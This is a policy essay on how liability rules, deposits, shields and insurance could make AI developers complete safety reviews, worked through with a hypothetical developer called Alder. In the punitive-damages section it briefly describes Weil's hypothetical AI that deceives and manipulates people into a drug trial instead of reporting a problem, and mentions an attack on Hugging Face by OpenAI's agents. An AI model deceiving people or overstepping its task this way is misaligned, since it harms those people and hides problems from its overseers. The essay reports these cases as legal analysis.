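A lawsuit against OpenAI shows why plaintiffs must prove causation as well as breach. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch before Google. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Even if the parents prove that the safety review was inadequate, they still have to show that this caused their son's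 death.

Developers also use contracts to pass responsibility to customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The injured patient never agreed to those terms and can still sue the developer, but a customer that accepted them may have to bear its own losses. A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

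### What each standard makes of a skipped review

Under negligence law, a skipped review is evidence of breach, even if every other developer skips review too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. The paper concludes that voluntary AI standards can already carry legal weight, since courts consider what is reasonable as well as what is common.

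Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later expressed the comparison as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose skipping the review adds a 2% chance that Alder's model causes a $500 billion loss, an expected harm of $10 billion. Reviewing costs Alder the $4 billion it would gain by releasing first, so skipping the review is negligent under Hand's formula.

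In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law is too narrow for AI. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Similarly, Weil expects a developer that ran all the standard tests to escape liability when someone defeats its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This gap is serious when a reviewed model does harm, but it matters less for enforcing a review rule, because skipping a standard test is the kind of carelessness courts look for.

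Product liability concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct, so the victim usually has to prove a defect, for example by showing that a safer design was feasible or that the warnings were inadequate. Whether the developer completed a safety review doesn't determine whether its model is defective. American courts also haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. Faegre Drinker (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal court let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots had allegedly misled a boy into believing they were real people and contributed to his suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial on whether the chatbot was defective.

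The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office. It would also treat violations of safety laws as defects, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. If a safety law required a review, a victim could prove a defect by showing that no review was done.

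Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under this standard, Alder would pay for an accident whether or not it had reviewed the model, so a review would save it money only by making an accident less likely.

| Standard | What the victim must prove | What a skipped review changes | What a completed review changes |
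|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation and loss | It is evidence of breach | It is evidence of care |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the loss | Little, unless the law treats it as a defect | Its records may help either side |
| Strict liability | That the dangerous activity caused the loss | Nothing, except that harm is more likely | Nothing, except that harm is less likely |

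### When a review rule sets the standard of care

A review rule can make it easier for a victim to prove negligence. In many American states, breaking a safety law is negligence in itself if legislators meant the law to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. The jury then does not have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have reviewed the model. Other states treat the violation as evidence of negligence, or presume negligence unless the defendant rebuts it. The victim still has to prove that the violation caused the harm.

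A duty to review would help victims much more than the duties to publish in current state laws, because a developer's failure to post its safety plan rarely injures anyone. Legislators can prevent victims from relying on a breach in private lawsuits, so a review rule should specify whether victims may do so.

Complying with a safety law is normally evidence of care but not conclusive proof. Legislators can make it a full defence. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device barred state-law claims over the device's safety. A year later it ruled that federal approval of a drug's label did not bar a claim that the warning was inadequate. Congress had written a clause overriding state requirements for devices but not for drugs.

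A full defence gives developers another reason to complete the review, but it fits badly with a rule that doesn't require them to pass. A developer could find that its model helps people attack hospitals, release it anyway, and be immune from liability when someone uses it in an attack. A narrower defence could cover only dangers that the required tests looked for and didn't find, leaving the developer liable for the dangers it knew about.

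### Why Alder expects to pay too little

If Alder expected to pay for all the harm it risks, it would review, because the expected harm of $10 billion exceeds the $4 billion gain from skipping. But Alder's assets are only $200 billion, and a court finds it liable only half the time. It therefore expects to pay 2% × 0.5 × 200, or $2 billion, and skips the review.

| | Calculation | Expected damages | Does Alder review? |
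|---|---|---|---|
| Alder can pay in full and victims always prove their case | 2% × 500 | 10 | Yes |
| Alder has only 200 | 2% × 200 | 4 | Indifferent |
| Victims prove their case half the time | 2% × 0.5 × 500 | 5 | Yes |
| Both limits apply | 2% × 0.5 × 200 | 2 | No |

Neither limit alone brings expected damages below the gain. Together, they remove four-fifths of what Alder should expect to pay.

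The economist Steven Shavell analysed the first limit in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do takes too little care, because it ignores the harm it couldn't pay for. Alder would lose 200 in either a $500 billion disaster or a $5 trillion one, so it has no more financial reason to prevent the larger one. A developer can make the problem worse by releasing its riskiest models through a subsidiary with few assets, or by keeping its assets abroad, where a judgment is hard to enforce. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments.

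Claimants can fail to prove their case for several reasons besides the difficulty of tracing an attack. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that claimants are at a disadvantage because AI systems are opaque and many companies help build and deploy them. Some harms have no obvious claimant. Weil points out that nobody could sue if AI systems interfered in an election. Nor could a victim plausibly sue a developer whose release pushed a rival to rush out the model that did the harm.

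### Making proof easier

A legislature could reverse the burden of proof when review records are missing, so that the court presumes a review would have prevented the harm unless the developer proves otherwise. Judges can already let juries assume that evidence a party destroyed was unfavourable to that party. But that rule doesn't clearly apply to a test that a developer never ran, so under current law, Alder may be better off with no record than with a bad one.

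The effect depends partly on accidents that a review wouldn't prevent. Suppose a reviewed model still has a 1% chance of causing the $500 billion loss, while an unreviewed one has a 3% chance, so skipping the review still adds 2 percentage points. If victims have to show that a review would have helped, Alder pays only for that added risk. Under the presumption, it pays for nearly all accidents after skipping, because without records it can rarely show that an accident would have happened anyway. If courts find it liable 90% of the time, it expects to pay 3% × 0.9 × $200 billion, or $5.4 billion. A developer that reviewed with reasonable care pays nothing, so Alder does better by reviewing.

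One objection is that Alder would sometimes pay for harm it didn't cause, but the presumption works because of this. If courts found Alder liable 90% of the time but only for the extra 2%, it would expect to pay 3.6 and would still skip the review. A more practical worry is that a developer could defeat the presumption with a thin review, or be unfairly subject to it after losing its files. Courts could avoid most disputes about lost files by relying on the copy that the developer sent to the regulator before release.

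Weil would instead have courts treat creating powerful systems that nobody fully understands as abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes doing this by statute for catastrophic harm in its *strict liability model bill full* (2026), so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. Its *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) adds that developers who publish a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of it.

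Courts may resist applying strict liability to AI on their own, because they usually reserve it for uncommon activities and AI is now in everyday use. Strict liability could also deter too much AI development. Weil replies that developers would slow down only when the expected harm rivals the benefits, which is when society should want them to. But developers receive only part of the benefits, through the prices they charge. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might hold back a model that does more good than harm.

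Strict liability is also weak at enforcing a review rule because it makes Alder pay for accidents even after a proper review. With a 90% chance of a finding, Alder expects to pay 5.4 if it skips the review and 1.8 if it does the review. The difference of 3.6 is too small to deter skipping. Negligence with a reversed burden of proof does deter skipping at the same assets and rate of proof. Shavell similarly finds that limited assets weaken deterrence less under negligence, because a careful company escapes liability altogether. Strict liability is still better for compensating people hurt by a reviewed model.

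### Punitive damages for survivable accidents

Weil has a separate proposal for disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer had also risked a catastrophe.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't find enough volunteers. It manipulates people into taking part instead of reporting the problem, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The injuries are small enough to compensate. But the incident shows that the system deceives people in ways its makers didn't intend, and a more capable system might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the companies responsible pay for that larger risk as well. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks like the kind of accident he has in mind.

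The proposal depends on how often such warnings occur. Alder already expects to pay 2 for the possible catastrophe, so punitive damages must add another 2. If courts still find Alder liable half the time, the punitive award must be as follows.

| Chance that skipping leads to a survivable accident | Such accidents per catastrophe | Smallest punitive award that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 20 |
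| 2% | 1 | 200 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 400 |

Alder could pay 20, but paying 200 would take everything it has, and it could not pay 400. Weil accepts this limit. He estimates that with 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with only ten warnings, they would probably not deter the most extreme risks. If warnings turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before release.

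American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If a survivable accident caused $100 million in losses, an award of nine times that would be $900 million, far below the $20 billion needed even in the most favourable row. In 2007 the Court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and Weil's award would be for risks to those people. A legislature could create a separate civil penalty for the risk, but that would be closer to a fine than to damages.

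Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen, and Weil says doing so needs better methods. A developer that might owe $20 billion for a small accident has a strong reason to hide it or settle quietly with the victims. Mandatory incident reporting would help, although regulators already struggle to get complete reports.

### A deposit before release

Tan's proposed deposit addresses developers' limited assets by collecting the money in advance. Before release, a developer would place the money with an independent custodian or raise it through a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. Only the developer that releases can lose the deposit, so it doesn't cancel out in Tan's model as the shared danger does.

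Tan describes two different deposits without distinguishing them. In his text, a developer that releases without independent safety certification forfeits the deposit, whether or not the model does harm. In his equation, it loses the deposit only if the model proves misaligned. As before, I is the cost of deployment, π the chance that the system is safe, and D the loss to each player in a catastrophe. If K is the deposit and the winner takes everything, the prize at which a player rushes to deploy first is:

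- if the developer forfeits K only when the model is misaligned: (I + (1 − π)K) / π
- if the developer forfeits K for any uncertified release: (I + K) / π

Tan wants this threshold to reach the level at which deployment benefits the two players jointly, (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π. His equation then gives K = 2D, which he calls the double liability rule. The deposit described in his text needs to be only 2(1 − π)D, because the developer is certain to lose it. With π = 0.8, that is a fifth of 2D.

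| When the developer forfeits the deposit | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the model is misaligned | 200 | 400 |
| For any uncertified release | 40 | 80 |

Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks that the rule is useful for severe but survivable accidents, and that a smaller deposit would still help. Under his equation, a deposit of 50 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 25 when D = 100. Under the terms in his text, the same deposit would raise it to 75, above the social level of 62.5.

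The difference is even larger for Alder. If it loses the deposit only when the $500 billion accident happens, the deposit has to be 200, since 2% of 200 is 4. If it loses the deposit for releasing without a certificate, 4 is enough when detection is certain, and 8 is enough when the probability of detection, p, is 0.5. Detection should be close to certain, as it is when a law requires approval before release.

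The deposit in Tan's text is a fine that the developer pays in advance. It requires no victim or proof of causation, and it is already paid if the developer later runs out of money. But a developer that gets a certificate after a superficial review recovers its money, so the deposit is only as effective as the certification. A developer might also refuse to post the deposit and release anyway, so the regulator would still need the power to block the release. A deposit of several billion dollars could keep a smaller company out of the market even if it intended to follow the rule. Lending against the deposit would reduce that problem, provided the lender bore none of the loss if the deposit were forfeited.

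### The dispute over shields

A liability shield limits or removes a developer's duty to pay damages. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* notes that OpenAI previously backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, to limit liability for harm involving AI. In September 2026 Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told a House committee that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should refuse. He argued that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying "We cannot absolve you of responsibility".

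Bessent confused two requests. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations between companies, which wouldn't stop an injured person from suing. The Illinois bill did concern liability for harm, so Bessent's objection applies much better to OpenAI's position on that bill than to Amodei's essay.

The main proposals in Congress that autumn would have expanded liability. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes it as a way to help injured people win damages.

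Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act a week earlier. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face criminal and civil liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The words "had reason to know" are important for a review rule because, without them, a developer could protect itself by not testing what its agents can do.

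A liability shield can weaken or strengthen enforcement, depending on what a developer must do to get it. An unconditional cap of $50 billion would cut Alder's expected damages for skipping review from 2 to 0.5. A shield available only after a completed review would leave those damages in place and reward reviewing. Suppose Alder faces strict liability and courts find it liable half the time. With no shield, it expects to pay 3 if it skips and 1 if it reviews. With a conditional shield, it expects to pay 3 if it skips and nothing if it reviews, so skipping adds 3 to its expected damages instead of 2. That is still less than the 4 it gains by skipping, and people hurt by a reviewed model would lose their claim.

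Kierans and colleagues cite as a precedent a 1957 American law that caps nuclear operators' liability. They argue that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards. Weil answers that a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims, because a developer whose liability is capped has little reason to prevent the worst disasters. His objection is strong against an unconditional cap, but weaker for disasters whose damage would far exceed the developer's assets, because the developer ignores most of that loss even without a cap.

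### Europe's new product liability law

In early 2025, the European Union abandoned its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove fault and causation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which serves part of the same purpose, applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

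The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must presume one too if the victim shows that the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A required safety review could count as such a requirement, but it isn't settled whether the EU AI Act's testing duties for general-purpose models do. The developer can try to rebut the presumption in either case.

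But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for losses such as injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data. A company whose business stops after a cyberattack has to rely on national law instead. If lost business made up most of the damage from Alder's $500 billion accident, the directive would add little to the $2 billion that Alder already expects to pay.

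## Using insurance terms

An insurer pays the claims after an accident, so it has a reason to ask about the safety review beforehand. This works only if the developer expects to pay damages, because a company that nobody can sue has no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on California's expert report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. Insurers also pay less when victims have trouble proving their case, which gives them less reason to ask about the review.

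### What an insurer can do about a skipped review

| Lever | How it works | When it affects the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of cover | The insurer won't sell a policy for an unreviewed model | Before release, if the developer needs the policy |
| Condition of cover | The policy is valid only if the developer completes the review | Before release if the insurer asks for proof, otherwise after a claim |
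| Premium | The insurer charges more for a missing review or a bad result | When the developer buys or renews the policy |
| Inspection | The insurer's experts examine the model and its records | While the policy runs |
| Deductible | The developer pays the first part of any loss | After harm |
| Exclusion | The policy doesn't pay for certain losses, such as harm from an unreviewed model | After harm |
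| Refusal to pay | The insurer rejects a claim because the developer lied when it applied | After harm |

Insurance terms that take effect only after harm do little to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose Alder has $20 billion of cover, falsely tells its insurer that it completed the review, and then causes the $500 billion accident. If the insurer refuses to pay, Alder is no worse off, because it would lose its $200 billion of assets either way, but the victims get $20 billion less. After a $10 billion accident, the same refusal would cost Alder $10 billion.

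Insurers do use this power. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack, saying the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer agreed to the cancellation. Legislators can protect victims by requiring the insurer to pay them first and then recover the money from the policyholder, as many countries do with compulsory car insurance.

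A condition of cover is more useful if the insurer asks for the review file before the policy starts. Some AI policies already cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. If the policy also recorded the hash of the reviewed model, Alder would lose its cover by releasing a different version. Inspections could detect the switch before an accident happened.

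Insurers can also put pressure on executives personally. Companies buy directors-and-officers cover to protect executives who are sued over their decisions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That would worry the people who approve releases, but it would also give them a reason to discourage staff from reporting problems.

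### Why the premium deters little

A fair premium equals the insurer's expected payout. Skipping the review adds a 2% chance of the $500 billion accident, and courts find Alder liable half the time. For a $20 billion policy, the fair surcharge for skipping is 0.02 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $0.2 billion. Alder gains $4 billion by skipping, so it will pay the surcharge and skip the review.

Alder also expects to lose $2 billion of its own assets by skipping, which brings the total to $2.2 billion. The surcharge would have to be $2 billion to make up the difference, and a fair surcharge that large would require a $200 billion policy.

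No insurer sells a policy like that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that even companies with several large policies can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover in total. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. Cover for AI errors is far smaller. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy that covers up to $50 million.

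| Size of policy | Fair surcharge for skipping | Share of the $4 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | 0.0125% |
| $2 billion | $20 million | 0.5% |
| $20 billion | $200 million | 5% |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | 50% |

Insurers usually charge more than the fair price for a risk they don't understand. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover. At 10%, a $20 billion policy would cost $2 billion. But Alder would pay most of that whether or not it reviewed, so only the rest would affect its choice. An insurer that charged an extra $2 billion for skipping the review would be charging ten times the fair surcharge, and a competitor could undercut it.

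### Making cover a condition of release

Alder can ignore an insurer's refusal of cover if the law lets it release its model uninsured. If the law requires cover, the insurer becomes a licensing body and its refusal works like a regulator's block. The threat of refusal then deters Alder from skipping review if Birch reviews and the insurer has at least a 0.4 chance of noticing.

However, an insurer acting as a licensing body makes money by approving models. An unreviewed model costs the insurer an extra $0.2 billion on average, so it could charge Alder $0.3 billion more and still profit. Alder would willingly pay that. The law therefore has to make a completed review a condition of the compulsory cover, instead of letting each insurer decide whether to require one.

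Insurers have an advantage over regulators in spotting thin reviews, though not in checking for missing files. On a $20 billion policy, each thin review an insurer misses costs it $200 million on average, so it could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars examining one model, which few regulators could afford. On a $50 million policy, the insurer has only $0.5 million at stake, enough to pay for a few weeks of expert time. Similarly, Trout reports from conversations in the industry that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

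### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else bears part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose skipping the review also adds a 20% chance of a smaller accident that costs $10 billion, and courts again find Alder liable half the time.

| Alder's insurance | What Alder expects to pay for skipping, from the smaller accident alone |
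|---|---|
| None | $1 billion |
| Full cover, at the same premium whether or not it reviews | Nothing |
| The same, with a $2 billion deductible | $0.2 billion |
| Full cover, at a premium that reflects the review | $1 billion |

If Alder could pay for an accident from its own funds, even a perfectly priced policy only restores the incentive to be careful that it had without insurance. Insurance can make developers more careful than liability alone would only if it corrects some other problem.

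Trout builds his framework on this point. He first looks for distortions, meaning reasons why companies take too little care even when the law holds them liable. The best known is that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does. Trout doubts that insurers would do much about this at the largest developers, which could pay $20 billion themselves. He thinks other distortions are more important in AI:

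- Developers race for market share.
- They spend too little on safety research because rivals benefit from the results.
- Each ignores the damage that its accident would do to the whole industry's reputation.
- Founders tend to be overconfident, and the developer that most underestimates a danger is likely to build the riskiest system first.

These problems are worst for rare, very large accidents that hurt people who aren't customers. Bystanders can't respond to an injury by no longer buying the product, as customers can, and a company has no experience judging a kind of disaster it has never had.

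Trout then asks whether insurers would do enough to outweigh the moral hazard. Research on pollution insurance suggests that the answer depends on the size of the loss. Cover for small, frequent spills has sometimes been followed by more pollution, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have made companies more careful. A likely reason is that insurers can learn from small claims as they come in, but can't wait to learn from a loss that could ruin them.

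He compares two ways of making insurance compulsory.

| | The mandate Trout rejects | The mandate he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small product accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
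| Exclusions | Many | None for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
| Who may insure | Any insurer, including a pure captive | Insurers with a high financial rating, but no pure captives |

A pure captive is an insurance company that insures only its parent. If Alder bought cover from its own captive, it would be promising to pay itself, and no outsider would examine the model. Trout expects the largest technology companies to use captives if the law allows it.

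He also expects commercial insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which would return any surplus to them. If they failed to agree on one, the government could force insurers into a joint pool, which would charge higher premiums. Either way, a single specialised insurer would probably cover the whole industry.

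By the arithmetic above, $2 billion of cover adds only $20 million to the cost of skipping review, so Trout's mandate would have to work through inspections and conditions. A mutual is unusually well placed to enforce these because its owners are competitors. If Alder skips review while Birch does it, Birch's profit falls from 10 to 4, while its half share of the extra claims on a $20 billion policy would be only $0.1 billion. Birch would therefore care about Alder's review mainly because the two compete, and joint ownership of the insurer would give it a way to insist on an inspection. Competition might also lead Birch to use inspections to delay Alder or keep newcomers out.

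Trout also points out that a single insurer can save money by keeping normal industry practice undemanding, because courts tend to judge negligence by that practice. The insurer would push careless developers up to the standard but might resist raising it. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, although it gives Alder less reason to complete a review than negligence with a reversed burden of proof. Legislators could avoid the conflict by setting the review standard themselves.

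Trout's employer would probably gain from compulsory insurance, though he writes that it did not fund the research. But the mutual he prefers would take business away from commercial insurers, so the proposal isn't simply an attempt to win customers for his employer.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required nuclear plant operators to carry this kind of insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Electricity companies had been unwilling to build reactors without insurance, which insurers were unwilling to provide. The Act also limited operators' liability and promised government help with larger losses.

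The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes how US reactor operators insure against accidents. As of July 2025, operators buy $500 million of cover for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that is the only seller. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor.

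| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | | $0.5 billion |
| Contributions from all operators | 95 reactors × $158 million | $15 billion |
| Surcharge if that isn't enough | 5% of the contributions | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more. The whole fund would cover about 3% of Alder's $500 billion accident. Collecting the full contribution would also take more than six years, because the regulations, as published in the eCFR, let the NRC collect no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year for one accident.

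The private premium averaged only about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. But the pool employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adds a surcharge for weaknesses they find. Trout cites evidence that the pool's ratings match the findings of the NRC and of the industry's own safety body, so they seem to reflect real differences in safety.

Under the regulations, the NRC can also suspend or revoke the licence of an operator without adequate cover. The law requires only as much private insurance as operators can buy on reasonable terms, according to the notice in InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC*, so it can't close the industry by requiring cover that nobody sells. For AI, the same formula might currently require tens of millions of dollars of cover.

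The largest payout so far followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This is good evidence that a pool can compensate people quickly after a moderate accident, but it is little help in predicting how the fund would perform in a catastrophe.

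The nuclear precedent is weaker evidence that insurers can enforce a safety review. The NRC reviews and licenses every reactor itself, so the insurers only add a second inspection. Reactors also change little from year to year, while an inspector of AI models would face new ones every few months. The shared contributions work because there are 95 reactors, whereas five AI developers would have to promise $3 billion each to raise the same $15 billion.

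### What cyber insurance failed to do

Cyber insurance, the closest commercial precedent, is less encouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers did little to make their customers safer, and that AI will be harder to insure well.

Cyber insurers started with little information about attacks because companies kept most of them secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers failed to anticipate a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

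Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires to judge a customer's security. A company could truthfully answer that it used encryption without revealing that the encryption was badly set up. Insurers therefore based premiums mainly on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. If Alder's insurer did the same, Alder would pay no surcharge for skipping the review.

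Some insurers made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied after a breach sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record came out in court. An AI insurer might similarly advise a developer not to run a test that could produce embarrassing evidence. This is another reason to require developers to file their test logs with the regulator before release.

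Trout replies that governments would struggle with the same uncertainty, since AI companies have most of the expertise. He adds that insurers can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much risk it removes, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout also argues that premiums based on a company's size can at least discourage it from releasing too much too fast.

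He cites nuclear insurance as evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of operation. The official estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, and later accidents showed that the insurers were closer. But insurers add a margin to premiums when they are unsure, so caution may explain part of their success.

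Both sides can be right about different parts of a review rule. An insurer can require a safeguard that is easy to check, such as a completed review file. But the failures that Schwarcz and Wolff describe happened because insurers couldn't tell good security from bad, and they would have the same problem telling a thorough review from a thin one. Trout himself asks, in an article for the Institute for Law & AI, whether outside verification will "devolve into box-ticking exercises".

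Competition between insurers makes thin reviews harder to stop. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers kept their checks light so as not to lose customers. Suppose each insurer notices a thin review and refuses cover 60% of the time. If Birch reviews and Alder can apply to only one insurer, that risk is enough to deter Alder from a thin review. If Alder can try a second insurer that judges independently, both refuse only 36% of the time, which is below the 40% needed to deter it. With five insurers, all refuse only 8% of the time. Insurers could reduce the problem by sharing their refusals, and a single pool or mutual would remove it.

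Brokers also put pressure on insurers. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that if they excluded AI risks, it would advise clients to buy cover elsewhere, according to the Hindustan Times. Marsh objected to exclusions, not safety conditions, but an insurer that demanded a thorough review could lose business in the same way.

### Losses that arrive together

Insurers can usually rely on accidents happening at different times. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses $20 million of cover each, and each has a 2% chance of a full claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $400 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $700 million. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use Alder's model, and the only risk is a 2% chance each year of a fault that causes a full claim from them all. The insurer's average payout is still $400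 million, but in a year when the fault occurs it owes $20 billion.

The fair premium is the same in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $20 billion available at all times and has to charge for that or refuse to sell. AI is close to the second case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments. A review would reduce the chance of a shared fault, but it wouldn't make the remaining losses more independent.

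### The market in 2026

Insurers have responded mainly by limiting what they cover. Since January 2026, they have been able to add three standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, the ordinary cover businesses buy in case they injure other people or damage other people's property. The National Law Review describes what each exclusion removes.

| Form | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
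|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products and completed work |

Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies across 49 states. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. These figures show that insurers want the option to exclude AI damage, but they don't measure how often insurers use it. AIG, for example, says it adopts the standard forms automatically.

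The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and they apply equally to reviewed and unreviewed models. A narrower exclusion could help enforce a review rule. If a hospital's insurer excluded only harm from unreviewed models, the hospital would have a reason to ask Alder for proof of its review. When Birch reviews, Alder would no longer gain by skipping its own review if such customers accounted for at least 29% of the 14 it would otherwise earn.

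AI developers can't buy nearly enough cover. George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic added that it might be unable to get any cover for some AI liabilities.

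Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers pool their data on incidents and agree on standards. They propose that insurers base premiums on tests of how a model performs, because AI changes too quickly for past claims to be a good guide. That would give insurers a direct use for the results of a safety review. Employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the co-authors, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

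### A government backstop

Trout and colleagues suggest a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and government backstops for the largest disasters. Under a backstop, the government pays losses above what private insurers cover. Some people in the industry have asked for one. Its effect on Alder depends on whether the government charges for it. In the table, Alder is assumed to have $20 billion of private cover, and the government covers the other $480 billion of the accident. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

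| Backstop | Private surcharge for skipping | Government surcharge | Damages Alder expects to pay itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Free | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fairly priced | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 5 |

A free backstop removes nearly all of Alder's financial reason to review. A fairly priced one raises the cost of skipping review above the gain of 4, because Alder pays in advance for harm that it could not pay for afterwards. This is the only insurance arrangement in this example that deters skipping through price alone. Trout has proposed charging premiums of this kind and spending the money on safety.

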